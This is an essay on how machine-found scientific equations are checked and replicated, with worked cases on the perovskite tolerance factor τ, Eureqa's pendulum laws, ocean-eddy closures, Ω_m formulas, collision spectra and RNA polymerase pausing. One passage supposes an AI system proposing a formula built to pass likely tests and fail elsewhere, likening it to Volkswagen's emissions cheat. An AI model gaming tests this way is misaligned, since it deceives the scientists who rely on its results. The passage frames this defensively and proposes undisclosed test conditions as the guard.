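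A reader can check an equation's units and its behaviour in extreme cases before doing any experiment. In one of their gas simulations, Internò and colleagues obtained E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where E is the energy per unit of volume, P the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed of the gas along one direction. The units agree, since P and ρv² are both energies per unit of volume. In a supernova simulation, where the underlying network had predicted poorly, they obtained E ≈ 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2). This formula never gives an energy above 0.35 at any pressure, although the energy of an ordinary gas keeps rising with its pressure.

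Checking units rarely settles whether an equation is right, because a constant can carry hidden units, as the constant of 1 does in Kepler's law. Extreme cases are often more revealing, but the reader needs some idea of what should happen in them. Someone who knew nothing about gravity would have no reason to expect the force to fade with distance. Cornelio and colleagues write in their 2025 review that constraints on a formula's shape usually ensure "plausibility, not provability". Outsiders can also test an opaque predictor on extreme inputs if it accepts them, but the orbit network could not represent a coordinate more than 50 Earth distances from the centre.

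Finally, an equation shows which conditions would test it most severely. In a variant of their experiment, with two bodies of similar mass, Vafa and colleagues obtained a force proportional to m₁/exp(r). If a tester scales this formula to agree with the inverse-square law at a distance of 1, the two agree again at about 3.5, where a measurement would do almost nothing to distinguish them. At a distance of 10, the inverse-square force is about 80 times stronger. The tester could also double m₂, which doubles the force under Newton's law but has no effect in the other formula. If both predictors were opaque, the tester would have to search for such conditions by running them on many inputs, and might still miss them.

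### What the proposer still controls

King points out that people usually choose a predictive system's problem, inputs and outputs, training data and measure of success. When the proposer publishes the resulting equation, an outside laboratory that tests it accepts many of these important choices, often without noticing.

Replication can confirm that a formula is accurate without showing that it predicts what people need to know. For example, a company might publish an accurate formula for the average strength of a new material, when an engineer needs to know how weak the worst samples are. Every replication could succeed without helping the engineer.

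Limiting the domain claimed for an equation can also make its errors harder to detect. If a proposer limits a formula for orbital periods to planets with less than a thousandth of their star's mass, leaving out the planet's mass causes an error of at most about 0.05 per cent. Most tests inside that domain would miss the omission. The proposer may still have set the limit in good faith.

The proposer also decides which data to supply. Vafa and colleagues left the pull between planets out of their simulations because it was small, so no formula fitted to those data could have included it. Outsiders can't discover such a gap by re-analysing only the proposer's data.

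On these points, CASP gives better protection than an equation does. Its organisers choose the categories, experimental groups supply the proteins, and assessors choose how to score the predictions. A proposer could have both kinds of protection by publishing an equation and letting others decide where to test it.

### When the proposer is the adversary

King says that nature is honest and "not an adversarial agent", unlike opponents in business, politics and warfare, who may try to mislead each other. This is a good reason to trust a well-run experiment, but it does not apply to whoever chose the formula. A company or an AI system could propose a formula that is accurate only where others are likely to test it.

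For example, someone could multiply the pressure in the ideal gas law by 1 − (T/2000)⁸, where T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the change is less than one part in a million, and at 1,000 kelvin it is 0.4 per cent. At 1,500 kelvin the formula gives a pressure 10 per cent too low, which could be dangerous if someone used it to design a sealed vessel.

An AI system could in theory propose a scientific formula designed to pass likely tests and fail elsewhere, but there appears to be no documented case of this. People have done something similar with software. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it.

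An equation makes some versions of this trick harder. A reader would ask what the extra factor in the gas law was for, whereas the same behaviour inside a large neural network could be very hard to find. But a proposer can also mislead by leaving something out, and then the reader has no suspicious term to notice. The solar-system formula omitted the star's mass without any intent to deceive, and it looked simpler than the full law. A search that uses only easily measured cases can produce the same kind of error.

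Testers can guard against both deception and accident by choosing the test conditions after the proposer has fixed the formula, without announcing them, and including some near the edges of the claimed domain. This works less well when the proposer can guess which experiments are too expensive for anyone else to run.

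## A worked case: the machine-found formula for perovskite stability

In 2019 a group of materials scientists published a machine-found formula that predicts whether a compound will crystallise as a perovskite. Other groups have since used it to choose materials, tested it on compounds outside its stated domain and proposed replacements for it. The choice of ionic radii table affects its predictions considerably.

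### Perovskites and Goldschmidt's rule

A perovskite is a crystal with the formula ABX₃ and a particular arrangement of ions. A and B are usually positively charged metal ions, and X is a negatively charged ion such as oxide or chloride. Six X ions surround each B ion at the corners of an octahedron. The octahedra join at their corners to form a three-dimensional network, and the larger A ions sit in the gaps. Perovskites' uses include solar cells and catalysts. Many other ABX₃ compounds crystallise differently, for example in needle-like structures whose octahedra share edges, so chemists want to predict a compound's structure before they try to make it.

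In 1926 the geochemist Victor Goldschmidt proposed a rule that treats the ions as hard spheres. If B and X touch, the repeating cube of an ideal perovskite has an edge of 2(r_B + r_X), where r is an ion's radius. If A and X touch, the edge is √2(r_A + r_X). Goldschmidt's tolerance factor is the second length divided by the first:

t = (r_A + r_X) / (√2(r_B + r_X))

When t is 1, the ions fit exactly. The network can tilt to fit around an A ion that is slightly too small, so chemists accept a range of values of t.

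Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *New tolerance factor to predict the stability of perovskite oxides and halides*, tested Goldschmidt's rule on 576 compounds whose structures were known from experiments. Even with the range of tolerance factors that best fit these compounds, 0.825 to 1.059, the rule classified only 74 per cent correctly. It was right for 83 per cent of the oxides but only 33 per cent of the iodides. Most of its mistakes were false positives, and it classified 51 per cent of the non-perovskites as perovskites. Goldschmidt's geometry shows whether the ions could fit into a perovskite structure, but another structure may still be more stable.

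### How the search found τ

Bartel and colleagues looked for a better rule with SISSO (sure independence screening and sparsifying operator), a kind of symbolic regression. It builds a huge list of formulas, screens them with a quick test and compares those that pass more carefully.

The search started from nine quantities: the charges of the three ions, their radii, and the three ratios between the radii. The program combined these by operations such as addition, division and logarithms, then combined the results again, for three rounds in all. This produced about 3 billion candidates. For each one, the program measured how much the values for perovskites overlapped with the values for other compounds, and it kept the 100,000 candidates that separated the two groups best. It then fitted cutoffs to each survivor and chose the formula that classified the most compounds correctly. The winner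 had ranked only 14,467th in the quick test:

τ = r_X/r_B − n_A(n_A − (r_A/r_B)/ln(r_A/r_B))

Here n_A is the charge of the A ion and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula predicts a perovskite when τ is below 4.18, and that cutoff is the only number the team fitted.

Parts of the formula make physical sense. The first term is large when the B ion is too small to hold six X ions apart. The term with the logarithm grows without limit as A and B approach the same size, and ions of similar size tend to form other structures. Bartel and colleagues admit that the role of n_A is harder to interpret.

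τ correctly classified 92 per cent of the 576 compounds, with a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent instead of 51. The team used 460 of the compounds in the search and held back the other 116, on which τ scored 94 per cent. Always answering "perovskite" would have scored about 54 per cent on the full set.

The formula is unlikely to fit by luck, even though the search covered 3 billion candidates. That is only about 32 bits of choice, and a formula with no connection to the structures would have a far smaller chance than one in 3 billion of matching 92 per cent of 460 yes-or-no answers. Bartel and colleagues write that the selection of a single formula "cannot overfit the data", which seems too strong as a general claim, though the held-out score supports it here. They also warn that the formula might miss a physical mechanism that the training compounds did not represent, a warning that later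 proved relevant.

### Three compounds by hand

The radii in this table come from the standard set that Robert Shannon published in 1976. They are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

| Compound | n_A | r_A, r_B, r_X | r_X/r_B | (r_A/r_B)/ln(r_A/r_B) | τ | Found in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaAlO₃ | 3 | 1.36, 0.535, 1.40 | 2.617 | 2.725 | 1.79 | Perovskite |
| NaBeCl₃ | 1 | 1.39, 0.45, 1.81 | 4.022 | 2.739 | 5.76 | Not a perovskite |
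| BaZrS₃ | 2 | 1.61, 0.72, 1.84 | 2.556 | 2.779 | 4.11 | Perovskite |

For LaAlO₃, for example, τ is 2.617 − 3 × (3 − 2.725), or 1.79. The same radii give a Goldschmidt factor of 1.0 for both LaAlO₃ and NaBeCl₃, matching the value Bartel and colleagues report. Goldschmidt's rule therefore predicts both are perovskites. The new formula separates them mainly because beryllium's radius is only a quarter of chlorine's.

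BaZrS₃ is a sulfide, so it lies outside the domain stated in the paper's title, and its τ is only 0.07 below the cutoff. If zirconium's radius were 0.68 Å instead of 0.72, τ would rise to 4.20 and the prediction would be wrong. Using the wrong radius for barium would have a larger effect. Shannon lists different radii for different numbers of neighbouring ions, and barium, the A ion, has twelve neighbours in a perovskite. A tester who used its radius for six neighbours, 1.35 Å, would get a τ of 4.52.

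Bartel and colleagues guard against this kind of mistake by giving a procedure for choosing each ion's charge and radius and releasing the values they used for every compound. They also show that a table designed to be more accurate can make the predictions worse. Other researchers had revised some radii to suit the heavier halides, and when the team used the revised radii for the 129 compounds those values covered, τ's accuracy fell from 91 per cent to 86.

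### Double perovskites

In a double perovskite, two different ions share the B sites. The search had used no compounds of this kind. To test τ on them, Bartel and colleagues took r_B as the average of the two ions' radii and applied the formula to 918 compounds from a database of published crystal structures. They report 91 per cent accuracy and treat this as evidence that the formula generalises.

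The formula's 91 per cent overall accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 868 of the 918 compounds were perovskites and always answering "perovskite" would have scored 94.6 per cent. The formula identified 806 of the 868 perovskites, so to reach 91 per cent it must have classified roughly half to two-thirds of the other 50 compounds correctly.

Many laboratories had made these compounds over several decades, for their own reasons. τ could hardly have influenced their work, which makes the data usefully independent. However, nobody chose the compounds to test the formula severely, and chemists publish successful syntheses more often than failures, which may be why the set contains so few non-perovskites. The same team also proposed the formula, gathered the compounds and scored the results. This test is closer to a check on held-out data than to a planned replication.

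A more direct test is to make compounds that nobody has made before. Bartel and colleagues published a list of 23,314 double perovskites that τ predicts to be stable. *Spin-Polarized Electronic Structure and Chemical Bonding Data for 2,500+ Halide Double Perovskites* (Walterbos, McEwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant experiment in which Kent and colleagues made five iodides with the formula Cs₂NaLnI₆, where Ln is cerium, neodymium, gadolinium, terbium or dysprosium. τ predicts that only the cerium and neodymium compounds are stable, so it was wrong about the other three.

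The misses were narrow. With Shannon's radii, τ runs from about 4.17 for the cerium compound to 4.20 for the dysprosium one. Bartel and colleagues convert τ into a probability, and a value of 4.18 corresponds to 50 per cent. All five compounds therefore had nearly even odds, so the misses and the two hits provide little evidence against or for τ.

Walterbos and colleagues report that τ is 84 per cent accurate for halide double perovskites, lower than for double perovskites in general. They used the formula to choose compounds for a database of computed properties. Of the compounds they chose, 160 had published crystal structures, and at least 27 of those appear in forms whose octahedra connect differently from those in perovskites. Not all of the 27 count against τ, because the selection included compounds with vacant B sites, for which Walterbos and colleagues raised the cutoff to 5.46,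 based on the highest value among known compounds of that type. This is a reasonable way to avoid missing candidates, but those known compounds can no longer be used to test the rule.

Researchers also use τ as evidence that a material no one has yet made would be stable. *Outstanding figure of merit at high temperature for DFT-based predicted double perovskite* (2025) calculates τ values of 3.85, 3.67 and 3.67 for three barium gallium oxides and concludes that they should form stable perovskites. Such papers show that the formula is easy to use, but they don't provide evidence that it works.

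### A new radius table for sulfides

Sulfides are a harder test because sulfur shares electrons with metals more readily than oxygen does, so treating the ions as hard, charged spheres is less accurate. Turnley, Agarwal and Agrawal (2024), in *Rethinking tolerance factor analysis for chalcogenide perovskites*, examined why the older geometric rules fail for these materials. (Chalcogenides are compounds of sulfur, selenium or tellurium; in this field, the term usually excludes oxides.) They did not score τ, but their explanation is directly relevant to it.

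Turnley and colleagues first object to the formula's inputs, the usual ionic radii, which Shannon derived from oxides and fluorides. They turned instead to a smaller set that he later derived from sulfides, and filled the gaps by extrapolation. To compare the two sets, they predicted how many sulfur ions would surround the B ion in each of 100 sulfides, using only the ratio of its radius to sulfur's. They were right for 49 sulfides with the oxide-based radii and 91 with the sulfide-based radii.

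The next table uses the better radii in τ as well, for five sulfides, with the cutoff left at 4.18.

| Compound | Found in experiments | τ with Shannon's usual radii | τ with sulfide-based radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaZrS₃ | Perovskite | 4.11 (right) | 3.73 (right) |
| CaZrS₃ | Perovskite | 4.55 (wrong) | 4.05 (right) |
| BaSnS₃ | Needle-like | 4.17 (wrong) | 3.73 (wrong) |
| PbZrS₃ | Needle-like | 4.25 (right) | 3.75 (wrong) |
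| BaTiS₃ | Hexagonal | 4.48 (right) | 3.82 (wrong) |

The new radii correct the prediction for CaZrS₃ but make the predictions for PbZrS₃ and BaTiS₃ wrong. All five compounds now fall below the cutoff, so the formula no longer distinguishes between them.

The cause is mostly convention. X-ray measurements give the distance between two ions but not the point where one ends and the other begins, so whoever compiles a table of radii has to fix the size of one ion and calculate the rest. Shannon's usual set gives sulfur a radius of 1.84 Å, while the sulfide-based set gives it 1.70 Å and gives the metals larger radii to compensate. The barium–sulfur distance is 3.45 Å in one table and 3.43 Å in the other, and the zirconium–sulfur distance is 2.56 Å and 2.55 Å. Goldschmidt's factor depends only on these sums, so it stays at 0.95 for BaZrS₃. But τ depends on ratios of individual radii, so it falls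 by almost 0.4 even though the distances hardly change.

The cutoff of 4.18 is therefore meaningful only with the radii that the team used to fit it. A tester who uses a different table of radii, even a more accurate one, is testing a different law.

### The score of 70.2 per cent

The most direct outside test of τ comes from Garzón, Himanen and colleagues (2026), in *ML-guided screening of chalcogenide perovskites as solar energy materials*. They collected 283 halides, sulfides and selenides with known structures, and used SISSO to find a formula of their own:

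τ* = |(r_A + r_B)/r_X + |r_B/r_X − ln(r_A/r_B)| − (r_A/r_X)³|

The formula predicts a perovskite when τ* is below 0.846. The team developed it on 80 per cent of the compounds, then tested both it and the older rules on the rest. The percentages in the paper correspond to 57 held-out compounds, of which 23 were perovskites.

| Rule | Accuracy | Perovskites identified, out of 23 | False alarms, out of 34 |
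|---|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt's t | 59.6% | 14 | 14 |
| Bartel and colleagues' τ | 70.2% | 19 | 13 |
| Garzón and colleagues' τ* | 91.2% | 19 | 1 |

Goldschmidt's rule scored 59.6 per cent, the same as always answering "not a perovskite". With only 57 compounds, chance could shift the score of a rule like τ by several percentage points, but it would be very unlikely to raise it to the 92 per cent reported in the original paper.

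The comparison favours the new formula in one respect, because its developers had data on sulfides and selenides and the search for τ had none. Garzón and colleagues also chose the inputs for their search by repeatedly splitting the dataset at random, so some of the held-out compounds in the final test may have influenced that choice.

Poor performance on sulfides does not seem to fully explain why τ's accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 70. Only about a quarter of the 283 compounds were sulfides or selenides. The rest were halides from Bartel and colleagues' own dataset, where τ had been right for at least 90 per cent of each kind. If the 57 test compounds had the same mixture, about 42 were halides, and τ should have been right for about 38 of them. It was right for only 40 of the 57, which would leave 2 correct answers among the 15 sulfides and selenides. Such a low score is unlikely, since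 guessing "no" every time would have been right for around 10 of the 15.

More plausibly, τ also did worse on the halides because Garzón and colleagues used different radii. They took Turnley and colleagues' radii for sulfides, selenides, bromides and iodides, and Shannon's for fluorides and chlorides. The paper does not specify which radii they used to score τ, but 13 of the 17 errors were false alarms, which larger metal radii and an unchanged cutoff would tend to produce. The 70.2 per cent figure may therefore reflect a mismatch between the formula and the radii used, as well as a real failure of the formula. Scoring τ again with the original radii would show how much each contributed.

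The new formula is sensitive to its inputs too. Garzón and colleagues report a τ* of 0.820 for BaZrS₃. Their formula gives that value with Turnley and colleagues' radii for barium and zirconium and the older radius of 1.84 Å for sulfur. Someone who took all three radii from Turnley and colleagues would get 0.67. The prediction for BaZrS₃ would be the same, but τ* for the hexagonal BaTiS₃ would drop from 0.97 to 0.83, making a correct prediction incorrect.

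### What the sulfides reveal

Better radii cannot fully fix τ. In BaZrS₃ and BaSnS₃, zirconium and tin carry the same charge and have sulfide-based radii of 0.85 and 0.86 Å, so the values of τ differ by less than 0.01. Yet BaZrS₃ is a perovskite and BaSnS₃ is needle-like. No cutoff could reliably separate pairs like this, and neither could any other smooth formula that depends only on the charges and radii, so the law is missing a variable.

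Turnley and colleagues suggest considering electronegativity, a measure of how strongly an atom attracts electrons in a bond. Tin is closer to sulfur in electronegativity than zirconium is. They added a requirement that the electronegativity difference between sulfur and the two metals be large enough, and the combined rule correctly classified 18 of 24 perovskites and 75 of 76 other compounds. However, they had chosen the limits using the same 100 compounds, so the result describes known materials more than it tests the rule.

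The original data gave little sign that electronegativity was needed. When Bartel and colleagues included electronegativity, ionisation energy and a second kind of radius among the inputs to another search, the best formula scored 90 per cent, compared with 89 for a similar search without them. The extra properties hardly mattered for oxides and halides. Testing more oxides might never have exposed the gap, but testing sulfides did so quickly. This failure was more useful than another success on familiar compounds would have been, because it limits the domain of τ without undermining its record within that domain and gives researchers a specific difference to explain.

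The explanation is still unsettled. Turnley and colleagues offer several hypotheses, including that shared electrons reduce the repulsion between metal ions and so allow other structures to form. But Carr, Glinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of chalcogenide perovskite instability*, used quantum-mechanical calculations and found stronger electron sharing between the B metal and sulfur in the perovskite structures than in the needle-like ones. They conclude that electron sharing does not explain why the needle-like structure is so common, and suspect electrostatic forces instead.

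The group, which includes Bartel, also tried to make CaTiS₃, one of the new materials that Turnley and colleagues had suggested. BaZrS₃, made by the same method for comparison, formed easily, but the calcium and titanium mixture separated into simpler sulfides, along with a calcium borate from the boron used in the reaction. This was a test by a separate laboratory of a prediction published in advance, but the prediction came from a rival's rule, not from τ. For CaTiS₃, τ is 4.61 with Shannon's usual radii, which agrees with the failed synthesis, but 3.96 with the sulfide-based radii, which does not.

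Carr and colleagues point out that tolerance factors of this kind compare possible structures for a compound but ignore whether it might break up into other compounds. They calculate that CaTiS₃ is unstable against such a break-up, but only by an amount that chemists have overcome in many other materials. Another method might still produce it, so one failed attempt is weaker evidence against the prediction than a successful synthesis would have been for it.

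## Other machine-found equations that have been re-examined or tried on new data

Few machine-found equations have as many existing measurements to test them against as the perovskite formula, and many restate laws that scientists already knew. Real, Rossini and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoNumerics-Zero* that, to their knowledge, symbolic regression has not yet discovered an unknown physical law. They add that the few searches on real experimental data were in specialised areas where it is hard to tell whether a formula is correct. They searched for faster ways for computers to calculate exponentials, a problem that involves no measurements, so that they could prove how large the errors were.

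Five other equations have received some outside scrutiny or been tested on further data. They concern pendulums, ocean currents, the matter in the universe, particle collisions and the copying of genes. Several of the tests used only simulated data, and the people who ran them had often proposed the equations themselves.

### Pendulum laws with a disputed origin

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* that a program, later known as Eureqa, had found laws of mechanics in motion-tracking data from oscillators and pendulums. Its results included Hamiltonians, which for devices like these are the total energy (kinetic plus potential), and Lagrangians, which are kinetic energy minus potential energy. Physicists had known these laws for well over a century, so nobody needed to test them. The new claim was that the program had found them "without any prior knowledge about physics".

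Hillar and Sommer (2012) dispute that claim in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They had no part in the original work. Their comment is a re-analysis with no new measurements. They worked through the published mathematics and ran a check on recordings that Schmidt and Lipson had put online.

They criticize the function that Schmidt and Lipson used to score candidate formulas. A search for conserved quantities needs a good score because some formulas, such as sin²θ + cos²θ, stay constant for trivial reasons. Schmidt and Lipson therefore compared rates of change. For two measured variables x and y, such as the two angles of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), the recordings show how fast x changes relative to y. A candidate formula f also gives a value for this ratio, and the score is highest when the two values agree.

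Hillar and Sommer prove that, in the version published for systems with more than two variables, the two values always agree. Let a be the rate at which the formula f changes with x alone, and b the rate at which it changes with y alone. The published recipe divides b + a(dx/dy) by a + b(dy/dx). If x is changing twice as fast as y, this gives (b + 2a)/(a + b/2), which equals 2 whatever a and b are, so every formula gets a perfect score, even a meaningless one. Schmidt and Lipson had done this calculation for the double pendulum's energy and got the right ratio, but any other formula would have passed the same check.

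The program did manage to tell formulas apart, so Hillar and Sommer infer that it used a different score from the published one. Most likely, they think, it compared dx/dy with b/a and allowed either sign. If x is a position and y its velocity, a perfect score with one choice of sign requires

velocity × (rate of change of f with position) + acceleration × (rate of change of f with velocity) = 0.

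Energy satisfies this condition because of Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century formulation of mechanics. With the other sign, the condition becomes Newton's second law for any Lagrangian whose kinetic energy is a sum of ½mv² terms. A double pendulum's kinetic energy also includes a term containing the product of the two velocities. Hillar and Sommer suggest this is why the program found the double pendulum's Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian.

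They tested the scores on Schmidt and Lipson's recording of a simple oscillator. The published score was flat, as expected from the proof. Their reconstructed score peaked at ½v² + 3x², the same formula they got from a score explicitly based on Hamilton's equations.

The amount of physics built into the reconstructed score depends on the system. For a single oscillator, the condition requires only that f stay constant as the oscillator moves, as any conserved quantity must. The condition is more restrictive when there are several moving parts. For example, if two equal weights are joined by a spring and nothing else acts on them, their total momentum is conserved as strictly as their energy, but v₁ + v₂ fails the condition for either weight's position and velocity. The criticism is therefore stronger for the double pendulum than for the single oscillator. It also depends on a guess about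 what the program computed, although the proof that the published score is flat does not.

*Science* rejected the comment, so the journal printed neither the criticism nor an answer to it.

None of this casts doubt on the conservation of energy. Repeating the pendulum experiments could confirm the law, but it would not show whether the program had started with mechanics built in. That question matters to a biologist who wants to use the same program on cells, where nobody knows the equivalent of Hamilton's equations. If the scoring rule already contained the physics of pendulums, success with pendulums is poor evidence that the program will work elsewhere. To check a claim about how a program found a law, outsiders need the exact scoring rule and preferably the code, not just the equation.

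### An equation for ocean eddies

Ocean eddies are swirling currents, about 10 kilometres wide near the poles and 100 near the equator, that account for most of the ocean's kinetic energy. Global climate models use grids too coarse to represent them properly, so modellers need a formula that estimates the eddies' effect from the larger currents. In 2020 Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton published one whose terms a program had selected from a library of velocity gradients and their products. The program used data from a detailed ocean simulation, with no measurements of the sea.

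Perezhogin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out the formula in *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization*. It uses the rates at which the water is spinning, stretching and shearing at each point. It multiplies the spin by each of the other two rates and adds a pressure-like term equal to half the sum of the squares of all three rates. The result, scaled by the area of the grid box and a constant close to 1, is the stress that the eddies exert. Differences in stress from place to place push the currents.

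The formula did well in Zanna and Bolton's tests against stored simulation data. Running it inside an ocean model is harder, because its errors alter the currents it uses as input at the next step. *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data* (Jakhar, Guan and colleagues, 2023) reports that Zanna and Bolton obtained stable runs only after weakening the formula's output.

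Perezhogin and colleagues put the formula into MOM6, a different ocean model from the one that had produced the original data. It generated too much numerical noise at the scale of single grid boxes. Modellers want such a formula to remove energy at the smallest scales, but this one isn't guaranteed to. To reduce the noise, the team averaged the predicted stress over neighbouring points four times in a row. The weights were 4/16 for the point itself, 2/16 for each of the four nearest neighbours and 1/16 for each diagonal neighbour. This averaging exactly cancels any pattern that alternates from one box to the next.

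With this filter, the formula improved the model's average state and energy distribution compared with the best existing schemes of the same type. The team tested it in two idealised oceans: a bowl-shaped basin with two layers of water, and a larger basin that crosses the equator and opens into a channel like the Southern Ocean. The same constant worked at a range of grid sizes, though the larger basin needed further changes to keep the model stable.

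This test used new code and new conditions and involved several new people, but Zanna was a co-author and all the data were simulated. The equation that passed was also slightly different from the 2020 one, and an outside researcher who had put the formula into MOM6 as printed would have reported that it failed.

### The same equation in other flows

Jakhar and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote Zanna and Bolton's paper, repeated the search for an equation instead of testing the one Zanna and Bolton had found. They also used a relevance vector machine, a program that fits a weighted sum of terms from a library and discards those whose weights are too uncertain. Their library had more than 500 terms. They applied the method to simulations of two-dimensional turbulence and of convection between a warm floor and a cool ceiling, with three cases of each.

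The program kept returning the same short formula, made of products of velocity gradients, or of velocity and temperature gradients for the flow of heat. Jakhar and colleagues identify it as the nonlinear gradient model, which researchers had derived by hand in the 1970s. Zanna and Bolton had already noticed the connection.

The derivation takes only a few lines. A coarse model stores the averages of u and v in each grid box, but its equations also require the average of their product. If u and v change linearly across a box of width Δ, with slopes u′ and v′, the average of the product exceeds the product of the averages by u′v′Δ²/12. For example, if u runs from 0 to 2 and v from 0 to 4 across a box of width 1, the averages are 1 and 2, and their product is 2. The average of uv is 2.67, so the difference is 0.67, which matches the formula's 2 × 4/12.

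This argument uses no properties of water and, as Jakhar and colleagues point out, applies to the product of any two quantities, physical or not. The number 12 depends only on how one takes the average. For a Gaussian average, which gives nearby points more weight, researchers conventionally choose the width so that the number is 12 again. Applying one average after the other changes it to 6. The table compares these derived numbers with some that the program found.

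| Flow | Type of average | Derived | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence, momentum | Gaussian | 12 | 11.7 |
| Turbulence, momentum | Box | 12 | 11.4 |
| Turbulence, momentum | Both | 6 | 5.7 |
| Convection, momentum | Gaussian | 12 | 11.0 |
| Convection, momentum | Both | 6 | 5.3 |
| Convection, heat | Gaussian | 12 | 9.5 |
| Convection, heat | Both | 6 | 4.7 |

A tester who averaged the data differently could therefore conclude that the published constant was wrong by a factor of two. Similarly, a chemist using a different table of radii would misjudge the perovskite formula. The search found no reliable formula with a fourth method, a sharp cutoff that removes all detail below a certain size.

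Straightforward mathematics predicts that all six flows would give the same formula, so their agreement is not strong evidence for a law of turbulence. It is mainly evidence that the program works and that the 2020 result was not a quirk of one simulated ocean.

The formula's predictions of the stress correlated at about 0.99 with the true values in the turbulent flows. But when Jakhar and colleagues ran it inside their simulations, all six cases were unstable at every resolution they tried. Fine-scale features grew until the simulation broke down.

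In two dimensions, they traced this to the formula transferring no kinetic energy between the small eddies and the larger flow. Real small eddies drain energy from the larger flow in some places and return it in others. Apart from the pressure-like term, which does no work on an incompressible fluid, the stress the formula predicts lies at 45 degrees to the directions in which the flow stretches and squeezes the fluid, so it does no work either. In convection, the formula poorly predicted how potential energy returns from small scales to large ones.

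The search had minimised the error in the stress and had not scored the transfer of energy. Testing on more held-out data of the same kind would have produced more correlations near 0.99. The fault appeared only when people used the formula for its intended purpose, and the outside group's analysis was needed to explain it.

Some of the original group have since turned to a neural network, which is harder to interpret than an equation. In *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models*, Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2025) first gave a small network the same three rates at a single point, and its predictions correlated highly with those of the 2020 equation. They then added the eight surrounding points, which the equation doesn't use. The new network improved the energy of the currents in an idealised ocean and in a global model covering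 1948 to 2007, again after minor adjustments for stability.

They did keep one advantage of equations by building the physical units into the network. When they trained it at one grid size and tested it on a finer one, it had an R² of 0.87. A network without the units had an R² of −2.71, much worse than guessing the average.

### Matter density in eleven simulation codes

Ω_m is the fraction of the universe's energy density that consists of matter. Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023), in *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_m$ from halo and galaxy catalogues*, looked for equations to predict Ω_m from the positions and speeds of galaxies, or of halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. They trained a neural network on halos from 1,000 simulated universes with values of Ω_m from 0.1 to 0.5, then used symbolic regression to replace each part of the network with a formula.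 The formulas depend on the relative speeds of neighbours a few million light years apart.

The team trained the network only on simulations from one code, Gadget, then tested it on halos from Gadget and five other codes. Its estimates of Ω_m were accurate to about 6 per cent, or 0.018 when Ω_m is 0.3, and the equations did about as well. The equations also worked on galaxies, but only after the team retuned one free parameter. These galaxies came from five codes that model star formation, exploding stars and black holes in different ways, and from simulations that varied 28 cosmological and astrophysical settings.

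Some of these tests were much more demanding than others. The team ran 1,000 simulations with different values of Ω_m for each of two codes not used in training, PKDGrav3 and Ramses, and 50 for each of two more, Abacus and CUBEP³M. It had only one Enzo simulation, with Ω_m set to 0.3175, so a formula that always returned 0.32 would have passed that test.

The people who tested the equation had also proposed it. Their co-authors include developers of some of the simulation codes, such as Romain Teyssier for Ramses and Lehman Garrison for Abacus. That is a good reason to trust that the simulations ran properly, but it doesn't make the test independent.

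A formula that works in several simulations may still not describe nature. The six gravity codes all assume the standard cosmological model, with cold dark matter and a cosmological constant, and solve the same equations of gravity by different numerical methods. A formula that works in all of them therefore does not depend on the quirks of one method, but a mistake in the shared assumptions would affect every code. The galaxy codes differ in more of their physics, so their agreement is more informative. Even so, modellers commonly adjust these codes until the simulated galaxies resemble real ones, so they are not fully independent either.

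Testing the equations on real galaxies would be difficult. They need each galaxy's full speed in three dimensions, and astronomers can usually measure only the part along the line of sight. (In a companion study, the group trained a network on one component of velocity, which is closer to what a telescope provides.) The retuned parameter is also a problem. In a simulation, the programmers know Ω_m and can adjust the parameter until the answer is right. Astronomers would have to take the parameter's value from simulations or assume the Ω_m they were trying to measure. They would also have only one universe to test on, with one value of Ω_m.

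Shao and colleagues tested the equations only on simulated catalogues. They speculate that the equations reflect a fundamental relation between Ω_m and how galaxies and halos are arranged and move. The simulations make that worth investigating, but observations are needed to show whether the relation holds in nature.

### A formula from published collision data

Makke and Chawla (2024), in *Data-driven discovery of Tsallis-like distribution using symbolic regression in high-energy physics*, used real measurements that other physicists had made and published. When high-energy particles collide, charged particles fly out with varying amounts of sideways momentum. The main dataset had 4,918 points in 81 groups, which covered different collision conditions.

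The program produced a formula close to the Tsallis distribution, which physicists already used for such data. One version is A(1 + p/p₀)⁻ⁿ, where A, p₀ and n are constants. It falls like an exponential at small p and like a power of p at large p. Makke and Chawla found the formula in some groups of data and then tried the same form on the others. They also considered results at three collision energies from ALICE, a separate experiment at CERN.

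The measurements came from laboratories with no stake in the formula, but the same two people ran the search and the tests. They refitted the constants for each group of data, so they tested only the shape of the curve, and a curve with three free constants can fit many smooth declines. They also report only successful results, explaining that they wanted to see whether the method could work at all. That is a reasonable aim for a first attempt, but without the failures, a reader can't tell how often the program would find this shape in data where nobody knew what to expect.

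### A prediction about gene copying

The equation with the strongest case for having been tested on new measurements comes from biology. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) studied RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. The enzyme frequently pauses as it moves along the DNA, and biologists do not fully understand what determines where it pauses and for how long.

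In their method, a language model suggests possible terms for an equation, and a program fits a weight to each. The program sets each weight to zero in turn and records how much the error rises on data not used for the fit. It keeps the six most useful terms and prompts the language model for more, exploring several lines of revision at once. The data covered pause sites in human cells, each described by 263 features, such as the nearby DNA sequence.

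The team then added data on methylation, in which cells attach chemical tags to DNA, and searched for an equation to predict how strong each pause was. The methylation terms in the resulting equation had a negative effect overall, so the team hypothesized that methylation within genes suppresses pausing.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers treated human colon cancer cells with 5-azacytidine, a drug that reduces methylation, and mapped the pauses again. If it was right, pausing should increase. In two separate batches, pauses were more frequent and stronger than in untreated cells. The reported p-values are 4.3 × 10⁻⁵² for frequency and 3.5 × 10⁻³³ for strength, based on about 3,000 pause sites per condition.

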